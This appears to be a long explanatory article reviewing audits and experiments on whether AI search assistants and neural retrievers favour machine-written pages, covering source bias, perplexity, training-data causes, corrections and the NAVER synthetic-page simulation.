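For the 16% in the Northwestern audit, the result depends on which whole-web figure replaces the unknown $\pi$. The ratio is 1.7 with Pew's 10%, so the assistants seem to favour machine-written pages, but it is 0.4 with the 33% of Visokay and colleagues, so they seem to avoid them. Neither figure is the right baseline, because hardly any page on the web is a candidate for a given question. For example, a shop listing for garden hoses isn't a candidate for a question about vaccine schedules.

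In Graphite's 2025 study, 18% of the articles ChatGPT cited were machine-written. Graphite concluded that AI-generated content does badly in answer engines, and the odds ratio is only 0.2 if the baseline is new articles, about half of which were machine-written by its own count. But the study also found that 14% of articles on the first two pages of Google results were machine-written, and against that baseline the odds ratio is about 1.3. Google's results are the better baseline because they at least cover the same subjects, though ChatGPT's candidates may come from elsewhere. On this evidence, most of the filtering happens before the assistant chooses among pages, and there is no sign that ChatGPT itself avoids machine-written articles.

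Ong drew the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. Ahrefs had found some AI text on 74% of new web pages and on 91.4% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, an odds ratio of 3.7. Ong acknowledges that the cited pages are not all new. If anything, this makes the result more surprising, because older pages should contain less AI text. But according to the article, 86.5% of top-ranking pages also contain some AI text, and with that baseline the odds ratio drops to 1.7. Page length or differences between the samples could explain part of the remaining gap.

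Outsiders can sometimes see part of the pool of pages from which a search engine chooses its citations. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, used logs from about 14,000 conversations and found that Perplexity's Sonar model visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. Running a detector on all the visited pages would show whether the choice of citations favours machine-written pages, but not whether the search that found those pages had already favoured them.

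### Comparing pages at the same rank

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats the ordinary Google results for a query as the visible candidates for citation in its AI Overview. The researchers record where each page ranks, whether a detector classifies it as AI-generated and whether the Overview cites it, so they can compare machine-written and human pages at the same rank. One of the four researchers, Gillham, founded Originality.ai, and the study uses the same types of query from the same source as the company's audit, so the two studies are probably not independent.

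Rank matters because machine-written pages tend to be lower in the results. In Graphite's 2025 study, they made up 14% of articles overall but only 7% of those in first place. Suppose an Overview cites half of the pages in the top ten and a tenth of those from 11 to 100, regardless of who wrote them. Suppose also that, over 100 queries, models wrote 50 of the 1,000 pages in the top ten and 1,350 of the 9,000 lower down. The Overviews then cite 25 machine-written pages from the top ten and 135 from below, out of 1,400 citations in total. Machine-written pages are 14% of the candidates but only 11.4% of the citations. This gap comes entirely from rank, but it could be mistaken for a bias against machine-written pages.

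Kakimov and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones even after this adjustment. The difference was largest near the top of the results. This is the best evidence among these audits that an assistant favours machine-written pages. However, the researchers attribute most of the difference to citations that did not appear in the retrieved results, which are hard to interpret.

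In the Originality.ai audit, 52% of citations came from outside the top 100 results. Of these, 12.8% were AI-generated, compared with 7.7% of citations from inside the top 100. Pages from outside the top 100 have no known rank and are in the data only because Google's AI Overview cited them. Nobody can count the pages that Google considered there and rejected, so we can't calculate what fraction of the machine-written pages it cited or compare that with the fraction for human-written pages.

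Query fan-out probably accounts for many of these pages, since Google, according to Search Engine Journal, cites the pages that appear most often across the results for the related queries. A page on vinegar as a weedkiller may rank first for one of these narrower queries but not appear at all for the question about the lawn. Most AI Overview citations come from outside the first ten original results, according to Ahrefs' *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10*. If publishers use models to target the narrower queries, the results for those queries may contain more machine-written text than the original results do. Google could then cite more machine-written pages from outside the top 100 without favoring machine-written text.

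Two pages with the same rank in the list can still differ in other ways. The machine-written one may be newer or answer the question in its first sentence, and Google may favour it for that reason. Detector errors could add to the effect. If a detector wrongly flags plain, formulaic human writing more often than other human writing, and Overviews tend to cite plain writing, then some of the apparent preference for AI-generated pages is a preference for a style that people also use. To separate authorship from these other differences, researchers need pairs of passages with the same content, one by a person and one by a model.

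## Do retrievers prefer machine-written text? The paired-passage experiments

Kakimov and colleagues could compare pages at the same rank, but not pages with the same content. Laboratory researchers can do this by having a language model rewrite a human passage and putting both versions in one index. A retriever that scored passages by meaning alone should rank each version higher about half the time. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* and found that neural retrievers ranked the rewrite higher more often. They called this source bias.

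### One passage in two versions

The researchers used two existing collections. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test queries, which are claims to check against the abstracts. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia documents and 7,830 questions that people asked Google. The researchers prompted Meta's model Llama 2 to "rewrite the following text" for each document. They didn't give the model the queries, so it couldn't tailor its wording to them. Most of its changes were small. For example, it changed "also called allelomorph" to "also known as an allelomorph" in a definition of "allele".

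The test only works if the rewrite is as relevant as the original. The researchers and some colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged the two equally relevant in all the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs, and they usually saw no difference in quality. Retrievers also did about equally well when searching only originals or only rewrites, so neither version is much easier to find when the other is absent.

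With both versions in the index, the top result for a query can be the relevant original, its rewrite or something irrelevant. If $H$ is the percentage of queries with the original on top and $L$ the percentage with the rewrite on top, the relative difference is

$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{H-L}{\frac{1}{2}(H+L)}\times 100\%$

A negative relative difference means that the retriever favours rewrites. ANCE, a dense retriever from 2020, ranked the original first for 15.3% of the SciFact queries and the rewrite first for 24.7%. The difference is −9.4 points and the average of the two is 20%, so the relative difference is −47%. The rewrite came first for 74 queries and the original for 46, while something irrelevant came first for the other 180. The rewrite thus took 62% of the 120 first places that went to either version, a smaller lead than −47% might suggest. The scale runs from −200% to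 +200%, and the favoured version's share of these first places is always 50% plus a quarter of the relative difference, ignoring its sign.

The same formula works with scores that cover more of the ranking and give less credit to lower positions. ANCE's relative difference shrinks to −17.3% when the score covers the top three results and −14.2% when it covers the top five, because the two versions of a passage often rank close together. An assistant that reads ten pages will therefore often read both, and if it cites both, the result is a circular citation.

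The other three dense retrievers favoured rewrites too. Across all four, the relative difference for the top result was between −25% and −47% on SciFact and between −7% and −52% on NQ320K. Rewrites by ChatGPT gave similar results. BM25 favoured the human passages, with relative differences of +23.9% on SciFact and +16.5% on NQ320K. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because human queries share more vocabulary with human passages. But when they had a neural ranker called monoT5 reorder BM25's top 100 results on SciFact, the relative difference became −67.3%, which means the rewrite came first twice as often as the original.

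### The same test on sixteen datasets

To test more than two collections, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocktail*, a benchmark of sixteen, again with rewrites by Llama 2. They tested eight dense retrievers and two neural rankers. The average relative difference was −29.7%, so the rewrite won about 57% of the contests. Each model averaged between −25% and −36%. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, was the only collection where the models slightly favoured the originals on average.

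Llama 2 might have seen the older datasets, including their queries, in training. The benchmark therefore includes 80 questions about events from November 2023 to January 2024, after Llama 2's release, to rule this out as the cause of the bias. The average on these questions was −39.3%, so the bias doesn't depend on Llama 2 having seen the questions.

BM25's average was +22.0%, but most of that comes from three datasets that share one collection of passages, MS MARCO. BM25 favoured the rewrites on five of the other thirteen datasets, so it can't be relied on to favour human writing. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of word-matching methods as varied.

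Single results are noisy, so the averages are more reliable. For Contriever, a dense retriever from Meta, the result on SciFact was −25.5% in the first paper and +1.5% in the benchmark, though both used Llama 2 rewrites of the same abstracts.

The more accurate neural models also tended to be more biased, with a correlation of −0.77 between accuracy and relative difference. The evidence is weak, since there are only about ten models and their biases are all similar, but it suggests that whatever makes a retriever accurate may also make it favour machine-written text.

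### The perplexity explanation

Dense retrievers usually start out as language models. Many are made by taking BERT, a small Google model trained to fill in hidden words, and training it further on queries and relevant passages. In their first paper, Dai and colleagues noticed that the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, meaning that their words were easier for BERT to predict. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that this lower perplexity is the cause of source bias.

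The first experiment varied temperature, the setting that determines how often a language model picks less likely words. Llama 2 rewrote the same passages at several temperatures. At low temperatures the text was more predictable (it had lower perplexity), and the retriever ANCE gave it higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets. Each point in that correlation is an average over all the passages at one temperature, so the result doesn't show that perplexity accurately predicts the score of a single passage.

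Wang and colleagues then drew a causal graph. In it, a passage's perplexity depends on its source (human or model) and its subject, since small talk is easier to predict than a research paper. The meanings of the passage and the query determine the passage's true relevance, which affects the retriever's score. The graph also shows perplexity affecting the score directly, and this is the disputed link.

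To measure that effect, it isn't enough to compare the scores of passages with high and low perplexity, because those passages may also differ in meaning. The researchers therefore used the source as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes perplexity but, if the rewriting works as intended, leaves the meaning alone. Their method has two stages. A first regression predicts perplexity from the source, and a second predicts the score from that predicted perplexity. Since there are only two sources, the result amounts to a simple ratio:

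$\beta_2=\frac{\text{mean score of rewrites}-\text{mean score of originals}}{\text{mean perplexity of rewrites}-\text{mean perplexity of originals}}$

If the rewrites score 0.3 higher on average and their perplexity is 0.6 lower, $\beta_2$ is −0.5. Wang and colleagues estimated $\beta_2$ for six retrievers on three datasets. Sixteen of the eighteen estimates were negative, and ten of those were statistically significant. Neither positive estimate was significant. On SCIDOCS, a dataset of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant.

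The ratio attributes the entire difference in scores to perplexity, which is correct only if rewriting affects the score in no other way. But rewriting also changes a passage's length and vocabulary. If a retriever scored shorter passages higher regardless of perplexity, $\beta_2$ would still be negative, because the rewrites are usually shorter. The regression therefore confirms that rewrites outscore originals but doesn't show why. The temperature experiment is better evidence because a model wrote all the versions, although temperature may affect more than predictability.

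### Why predicting words and judging relevance might be linked

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the effect. Let $L_1$ be the loss that BERT minimises when it learns to predict words, which corresponds to perplexity. Let $L_2$ be the retrieval loss, which is the relevance score with its sign reversed. If $d$ stands for the vectors that represent the words of a relevant passage, they prove that under certain conditions

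$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial d}=K\odot\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial d}$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and every entry of $K$ is positive, so the gradients of the two losses have the same sign in every entry. A small change to the vectors that makes the passage easier to predict also raises its relevance score. The researchers treat a rewrite as roughly this kind of change.

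The proof depends on three conditions. The averaged word vectors of a query and a relevant passage must point in the same direction. The rows of the matrix that turns vectors back into word predictions must have length one and be at right angles to one another. After training for retrieval, the encoder, which turns words into vectors, must be the exact inverse of that prediction step. Real retrievers meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also doesn't cover retrievers that represent a passage by a single summary token, or those based on models that generate text, as many newer ones are.

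If the theory holds, it explains why more accurate retrievers are also more biased in the Cocktail benchmark. A retriever that predicts words better would rank passages better and also be more sensitive to perplexity.

### Correcting scores at ranking time

Wang and colleagues turned their estimate into a remedy called Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), which removes the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

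$\text{corrected score}=\text{score}-\beta_2\times\text{perplexity}$

Suppose $\beta_2$ is −0.5. An original with a perplexity of 2.0 scores 10.0, and its rewrite with a perplexity of 1.4 scores 10.2. The corrected scores are 11.0 and 10.9, so the original now ranks above the rewrite. The method needs only 128 pairs to estimate $\beta_2$ and requires no retraining. A passage's perplexity is the same for every query, so a search engine can compute it once and store it in the index.

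The researchers estimated $\beta_2$ on web passages from MS MARCO and measured the correction's effect on the top three results. On DL19, a set of web search queries, the relative difference for the retriever TAS-B went from −49.2% to −10.0%, and its accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy dropped by more than two points in only one of eighteen cases, from 53.7 to 45.9 for a BERT retriever on biomedical questions. The correction worked poorly on SCIDOCS, where five of the six retrievers already had little bias. All six then favoured originals, and four were further from neutral than before. ANCE, for example, went from −1.6% to +26.3%.

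### Retrievers before and after training on labelled passages

ANCE and the three other dense retrievers in the first experiment had all been trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries with passages that people marked as answers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, suspected that this training caused the bias toward LLM-generated text. They tested retrievers trained only on unlabelled text, then retested them after different kinds of further training. The table gives the relative difference for the top result.

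| Training | Contriever on SciFact | Contriever on NQ320K | E5 on SciFact | E5 on NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | +19.9% | +17.7% | −117.2% | +51.0% |
| Plus MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% | −37.7% | −17.2% |
| Plus human passages from the test collection | −16.5% | +96.4% | −10.0% | +43.7% |
| Plus Llama 2 rewrites of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% | −16.7% | −5.7% |

Contriever favoured human text on both collections before it was trained on MS MARCO, and machine rewrites on both afterwards. Training on NQ320K's human passages instead led all four retrievers in the study to favour human text, by 33% to 96%. Training on SciFact gave mixed results. When trained on rewrites, the retrievers favoured machine-written text in seven of eight cases. This preference could reinforce itself if developers train retrievers on web pages increasingly written by language models.

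Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text, but in three of their eight cases the shift was towards human text. One of these was E5 on SciFact, where an extreme preference for rewrites became milder. After the training, the retrievers favoured rewrites in seven of the eight cases, mostly by a moderate margin.

The additional training also made some retrievers worse. One version of AugTriever put a relevant passage first for 46% of SciFact queries before training on MS MARCO and for only 10% afterwards. Its relative difference of −75.9% is based on about 29 queries. Contriever is the strongest case because the researchers used the published versions, which work well.

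Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly. They reattached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever, used it to compute the perplexity of both passages in every pair, and counted how often the passage with lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score. Guessing would give 50%. On SciFact, the figure for Contriever was 42.2%, and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO. With about 300 queries, the gap between 46.1% and 50% could easily be chance, but if perplexity were the main cause of the bias, the figure should be well above 50%. However, the reattached layer may no longer fit a retriever after training, which would make the perplexities unreliable.

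### What a retriever learns from labelled passages

Xion and Nejdl leave open why training on human passages should create a preference for machine-written ones. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Each training example contains a query, a passage labelled as the answer, and other passages, called negatives, that the retriever should rank lower. People tend to label clear, well-edited passages as answers, while the negatives come from a more mixed pool. A retriever can therefore learn to rank polished text higher, and text written by a model is usually polished.

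The researchers first checked where the bias occurs, using thirteen retrievers and fourteen of the Cocktail datasets. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five places from the human share, giving higher places more weight, to get a score between −1 and +1. For the five retrievers whose training focused on relevance-labelled data, the score was negative in all 70 pairings of retriever and dataset. It averaged about −0.10, equivalent to a 55 to 45 split in favour of machine-written text. The other eight retrievers showed no common pattern. Three of them had been trained without relevance labels, and after the researchers trained those three on MS MARCO, the retrievers favoured machine-written rewrites in 38 of 42 pairings.

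The labelled passages differ in style from the rest of MS MARCO. Their perplexity is lower by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they use slightly rarer words. Llama 2 rewrites differ from originals in the same two ways, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for perplexity and a seventh for word rarity. These differences are small, but small differences can decide which of two passages with the same meaning ranks higher.

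Huang and colleagues show mathematically how style gets into the score. Under the usual training method, the ideal score is the logarithm of a ratio that compares how often a passage would appear as an answer to the query and how often it would appear as a negative. That logarithm splits into a part for meaning and a part for style:

$\text{style part}=\ln\frac{p(\text{style}\mid\text{answer, same query and meaning})}{p(\text{style}\mid\text{negative, same query and meaning})}$

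Suppose 60% of answers are polished but only 40% of comparable negatives are. A polished passage gains ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and an unpolished one loses 0.41. The polished version of the same passage would score 0.81 higher, even though the retriever was never trained on machine-written text. If answers and negatives were equally polished, the style part of the score would be zero.

The vectors of actual retrievers fit this account. Huang and colleagues calculated the average step from an original's vector to its rewrite's, and the average step from a negative to a labelled answer. The two average steps point in similar directions, much more similar than those of random vectors. But the steps for individual rewrites vary a lot. In one dataset, the typical step had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

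Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, found independent support without using source bias. They added the marker "[X]" to 90% of the relevant passages in a training set and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on this set were worse at finding relevant passages that lacked the marker, even in a test where the marker was unrelated to relevance. In three large retrievers that developers use, a simple classifier could often tell from a passage's vector, without any query, whether people had labelled the passage relevant. The classifier did little better than chance on SciFact but well on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K. This may be why training on SciFact had no consistent effect in Xion and Nejdl's experiment, while training on NQ320K had a large one.

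The two training-data papers conflict on the direction of the NQ320K effect. Huang and colleagues tested a published retriever trained only on Natural Questions and found a strong preference for rewrites on all fourteen datasets, with an average of −0.26. Xion and Nejdl trained on questions from the same source and found a strong preference for human text. The conflict could come from a different choice of negatives, or from Xion and Nejdl training and testing on the same collection of passages. Until someone trains one retriever under both setups, we can't predict from a dataset's name which kind of text it will push a retriever to prefer.

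### What remains of the perplexity account

Perplexity may still be part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues confirmed with a second language model that the rewrites have lower perplexity in all twelve collections they checked. They also found that passages with lower perplexity get slightly higher scores, with correlations of −0.02 to −0.03 over 57.6 million query-document pairs. These correlations explain about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Most of those documents differ in content, however, so the effect could be larger between two versions of the same passage.

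The claim that source bias is inherent in retrievers based on language models looks wrong. Contriever also began as BERT, yet it favoured human text until it was trained on MS MARCO. More likely, retrievers learn to favour several features of polished text, including lower perplexity, when their training data rewards those features.

Length also appears to contribute to the preference for machine-written text. Most of the Llama 2 rewrites in the Cocktail benchmark are shorter than the originals, so Huang and colleagues had a different model write versions longer than the originals. The five specialised retrievers still favoured the machine-written version in 64 of 70 cases, but the average preference shrank from −0.10 to about −0.05. The change of model may have caused some of that drop.

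### Reducing the bias in training or afterwards

If the negatives cause the bias, better negatives should reduce it. Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO with different kinds of negatives. The standard recipe, which includes negatives from the whole collection, produced an average bias of −0.097. When they used only passages that people had marked as answers to other queries, the bias was −0.023, and accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1. When BM25 picked the most similar of those passages to make the task harder, the bias stayed at −0.023 and accuracy was 0.478. The bias therefore depends on which pool the negatives come from, not on how hard they are.

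The average of −0.023 understates the remaining bias, because preferences for human text on some datasets cancel out preferences for machine-written text on others. The average absolute bias fell only from 0.099 to 0.050, and the retriever still strongly favoured rewrites on questions about COVID-19.

In their first paper, Dai and colleagues had proposed a different change to training, which adds a penalty with an adjustable weight whenever a rewrite scores higher than its original. On SciFact, this moved ANCE from −47% to +15% at a moderate weight and to +135% at the highest, where the original won 84% of the contests. Accuracy on human text held up. The method requires rewrites of the training passages, and the right weight is hard to choose in advance.

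A retriever that is already in use can have its vectors adjusted instead. Huang and colleagues averaged the step from original to rewrite over 1,100 pairs, scaled it to length one to get a direction $n$, and removed that direction from each passage's vector $v$:

$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$

In a comparison on five datasets, this method left 51% of the original bias, versus 65% for CDC. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases when the rewrites came from a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The comparison with CDC measured only bias, not how each method affects search accuracy.

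None of these methods makes answers more accurate, since in these experiments the two versions say the same thing. They mainly benefit whoever wrote the original, who gets the visit or the citation. Wang and colleagues make a similar point and add that readers may prefer the rewrite if it is clearer. CDC and the vector adjustment also respond to style, not authorship, so they would lower the scores of plain, predictable prose written by people. A publisher could avoid the correction by telling a model to write less predictably.

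### How closely rewrites resemble the web

The experiments most closely resemble real cases in which someone has a model polish their own draft, or a site republishes another site's article in new words. In both cases, the style changes but the content stays roughly the same. A search engine with a similar retriever might well rank the rewritten version higher, which would give human writers a reason to use a model too.

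Unlike the paired passages, most machine-written pages differ in content from the pages they compete with, and this could make the advantage larger. Valentini and colleagues found that the three large retrievers favour comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics over niche or fragmentary passages, even when both are relevant. Language models readily produce such summaries. A passage like the gardener's one-line tip about dandelions from the first section would be at a disadvantage, and the paired experiments can't detect this because they hold content constant. They also exclude pages like those Yu and colleagues generated, which are written around the words of likely queries.

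Other differences between pages could make the advantage smaller. A page that answers the question better should usually rank above one that is only more polished, so source bias matters most when two pages are almost equally relevant. That is less common on the web than in an index of paired passages.

The size of the bias also depends on which model rewrites the text. On SciFact, Wang and colleagues' figures for the top three results average −13.6% for Llama 2 rewrites and −4.4% for GPT-4 rewrites. The Qwen3-32B results suggest that the bias persists with newer models, although it was about a quarter smaller than with Llama 2 on the same five datasets. Nobody has shown how the bias changes when people edit the text or ask for a particular style.

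The experiments also leave out a page's age and incoming links. Machine-written pages are newer on average, which helps where an engine favours fresh pages, but they are more common on sites with few incoming links, which counts against them. A search engine can therefore show relatively little machine-written text, as Graphite found for Google's results in 2025, even if its retriever favours such text.

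## Filling the candidate pool with synthetic pages: the NAVER experiment

The paired-passage experiments compared each human-written passage with one machine-written passage, but on the web many machine-written pages can address the same question. Yu and colleagues, who work for the South Korean search company NAVER, simulated this by adding synthetic pages to a small pool one at a time. They published the results at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026.

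### Ten real pages and twenty synthetic ones

The team drew 1,000 queries with reference answers from MS MARCO and collected the text of ten pages for each query through Google's search interface. In each of twenty rounds, they added one synthetic page to each query's pool and kept the ten originals. The synthetic share was therefore 33% after five rounds, 50% after ten and 67% after twenty.

A ranker then chose ten pages from the pool, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, used them to write an answer with citations. The researchers compared two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also wrote all the synthetic pages, since a content farm would probably use a cheap model. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers against the references.

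The simulation ran once with each of the two sets of synthetic articles from the first section. The optimised pages were made by merging the originals, while the misleading pages were written without the originals and included planted errors. GPT-5-mini judged 51.7% of the originals correct, compared with 66.8% of the optimised pages and 38.4% of the misleading ones. A page that never mentions the answer presumably fails this check too, so many of the failed originals may contain no false statement.

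| Synthetic pages per query | Pool share | BM25: top ten | BM25: cited | BM25: correct answers | Model ranker: top ten | Model ranker: cited | Model ranker: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 5 optimised | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 10 optimised | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
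| 20 optimised | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| 5 misleading | 33% | 14.0% | 0% | 67.9% | 0.02% | 0% | 66.6% |
| 10 misleading | 50% | 24.3% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 0.01% | 0% | 69.0% |
| 20 misleading | 67% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% | 0.09% | 0% | 67.9% |

When optimised pages made up half of the pool, BM25's top ten held on average 6.8 of them and 3.2 originals. The ratio from the audit section is (0.68/0.32)/(0.50/0.50), or 2.1, so an optimised page was about twice as likely as an original to reach the top ten. With the model-based ranker, an optimised page was 3.2 times as likely. With only five optimised pages, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.6, but they could not have exceeded 2 because five pages can fill at most half of the top ten. BM25's top ten included 4.3 of the five on average.

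Yu and colleagues write that the model-based ranker consistently showed more optimised pages than BM25. It did in rounds 5 and 10, but in round 20 it showed slightly fewer.

The answering model raised the share of synthetic pages again. Among the pages it read, it cited optimised ones 1.5 to 1.7 times as often as originals under BM25, and 1.1 to 1.4 times as often under the other ranker. The optimised pages may have stated the answer more plainly, or GPT-5-nano may have been biased towards its own writing. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because GPT-5-nano wrote both the pages and the answers.

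These percentages can't be used to predict what will happen on the web, because Google's ranking had already selected the originals, while the synthetic pages entered the pool without having to be crawled, indexed or linked to. The starting pool may also have included some machine-written articles, since Google's results already contain them.

### Why the optimised pages ranked so high

The results for the misleading pages count against treating the 68% and 76% as evidence of source bias. The same model wrote both sets, so machine authorship alone can't explain why the misleading pages did so much worse. At a pool share of 50%, they took only 24% of the top ten under BM25 and one place out of 10,000 under the model-based ranker.

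For BM25, the likeliest explanation is that the optimised pages took rare keywords from the originals. When machine text isn't optimised this way, BM25 tends to favour human text on MS MARCO. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* reports a preference of 0.35 when people wrote the queries and 0.19 when GPT-4 reworded them, on a scale from −1 to +1 where positive values favour human text. Assistants write their own search queries, so human pages may have less of this advantage in practice than in the NAVER experiment, which used the original queries.

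Correctness probably helped as well. If each optimised page merges several originals, it has several chances to pick up the right answer, which would explain why these pages were correct more often. But correctness can account for only part of their success. With ten pages of each kind, the average pool held about 6.7 correct optimised pages and 5.2 correct originals. A ranker that chose only correct pages, whoever wrote them, would fill about 56% of the top ten with optimised ones. That is roughly a third of the way from 50% to 68%. (The calculation uses averages, and the number of correct pages surely varies between queries.)

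Other researchers have made similar pages on purpose to improve search. Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, had models summarise two or three relevant passages for a particular query. Human judges rated 79% to 98% of the summaries relevant, depending on the model and the test set. The summaries typically ranked above the median relevant passage already in the collection, and the researchers report benefits for RAG too. Zur and colleagues started from passages that people had already judged relevant, whereas Yu and colleagues merged whatever Google returned. Even so, a ranker that puts a good summary first may be ranking correctly.

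### The misleading pages

Misleading pages took 19% to 24% of the top-ten places in BM25's rankings. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as the share of misleading pages that reached the top ten, and call BM25 critically vulnerable on that basis. Only 1.9 of the 20 misleading pages, under 10%, got in during round 20. BM25 clearly ranked the originals higher. An original was about three times as likely as a misleading page to reach the top ten in round 10, and more than eight times as likely in round 20. BM25 can't check facts, so this probably reflects wording. A few false pages in the top ten could still do harm.

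The drop from 24% to 19% is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. If every page kept its score, adding misleading pages could never reduce their number in the top ten, because each added page would either stay out or replace an original page or another misleading one. The scores must therefore have changed, perhaps because the team recalculated word rarity and average page length for each pool.

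The model-based ranker excluded misleading pages almost perfectly, but probably not by recognising errors. About 3,800 of the 10,000 misleading pages in the round 10 pools were correct according to GPT-5-mini, and about 4,800 of the originals were not. The ranker still put nearly every original first, so it must have responded to something else, perhaps a clickbait tone or a lack of detail. Testing whether it can detect falsehood would require false pages that are otherwise as good as the optimised ones, which the experiment did not include.

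### Are the changes in accuracy larger than chance?

Yu and colleagues conclude that optimised pages leave answers as accurate as before or slightly better, and that misleading pages make them worse. All the changes are small. For a score $p$ on $N$ questions, the standard error is

$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times 0.31}{1000}}\approx 0.015$

or 1.5 percentage points. Two rounds use the same questions, so the luck of which questions were drawn partly cancels when one compares them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the difference between two scores on the same questions usually has about the same standard error as one score. That gives a 95% margin of about 2.9 points. If the rounds had used different questions, it would be about 4.1.

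No change from the starting score exceeded the margin. The largest rise was 2.5 points, with ten optimised pages and the model-based ranker, and the largest drop was 2.6 points, with twenty misleading pages and BM25.

Wang's rule is based on pairs of different models, and one model might vary less from round to round. The runs with misleading pages and the model-based ranker provide a check, because the answering model received almost exactly the ten originals every time. Its accuracy still varied, at 68.4%, 66.6%, 69.0% and 67.9%. That spread gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference between two rounds, close to Wang's figure.

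These four results also weaken the claim that misleading pages reduce accuracy whichever ranker is used. The model-based ranker kept them out of the top ten, so they can't have caused the variation in accuracy there. Under BM25 they may have reduced accuracy, since it was lower at each of the three later rounds in the table. The answers hardly ever cited misleading pages, but those pages took places from originals and may have influenced the text without being cited.

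Optimised pages may have raised accuracy slightly. With the model-based ranker, accuracy averaged 70.4% in the three rounds with optimised pages and 68.0% in the four rounds with essentially only originals. That is about three times the gap expected from variation between reruns, though four reruns give only a rough estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing pairwise differences with their standard errors. Yu and colleagues could calculate both from their question-by-question results.

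### Stable accuracy with fewer independent sources

Yu and colleagues mainly warn that accuracy can look good while source diversity collapses. They inferred the collapse from the share of synthetic pages rather than measuring diversity. That share is generally a poor substitute, because machine-written pages can be independent of one another, but the inference is reasonable here because all the optimised pages come from the same ten originals. At the start, the top ten pages were all real. By round 20, about two were real and eight were rewrites. An answer that cited five of these pages would typically include at least four rewrites, so much of the apparent agreement among its sources would be circular citation.

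The answers could stay accurate because the rewrites probably kept most of the useful facts from the originals. GPT-5-nano may also have been able to answer many of the questions without any pages, since MS MARCO is an old and widely used collection. The team didn't test this.

Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, avoided that problem by using 1,900 questions about fictional events. Four small models got 2% to 4% right without documents and 53% to 73% with one document. Adding copies or machine-written paraphrases of it, for a total of five, changed accuracy by at most about 3.5 points. But five documents of different types, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points over a single document. The dataset is synthetic, so this benefit came from variety rather than human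 authorship.

Much of the gain could come from having one clear document rather than from variety. A set of five types always includes an encyclopedia entry, and a single encyclopedia entry gave 70% to 85% correct answers, compared with 77% to 88% for all five types together. The single-entry figures come from a somewhat larger set of questions. For the largest model, one encyclopedia entry did slightly better than the full set. If one clear document is the main reason, accuracy can hold up as sources become less independent, provided a clear and correct page remains. This fits the NAVER results. However, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a reader can still check the answer against a separate source.

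### "Spiral of Silence": an earlier simulation with a feedback loop

In the NAVER experiment, the answers are never added to the pool. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, had already studied what happens when they are, using older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Five models each wrote a short text from memory on 200 questions from each of four datasets, and the researchers added these texts to a collection of human-written ones. In each later round, the models read the top five search results and wrote new texts, which the researchers also added.

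The first batch of synthetic pages took 65% to 86% of the top five places under three dense retrievers, and 20% to 58% under BM25. This improved search at first. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of questions with a correct answer in BM25's top five rose from 62.5% to 82%. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in all four datasets.

The number of machine-written texts explains part of that decline. By the tenth round, the collection held about fifty of them for every question, each written to answer that question, while nobody had added any human text. A retriever that ranked texts only by relevance might well fill the top 50 with machine-written ones.

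More worryingly, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five texts fell between the first round and the tenth, by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA. The models' own answers stayed about as accurate as before. Chen and colleagues found that the results had polarised by the end, with the right answer appearing in nearly all of the top five texts for questions the models answered correctly and in almost none for questions they answered wrongly.

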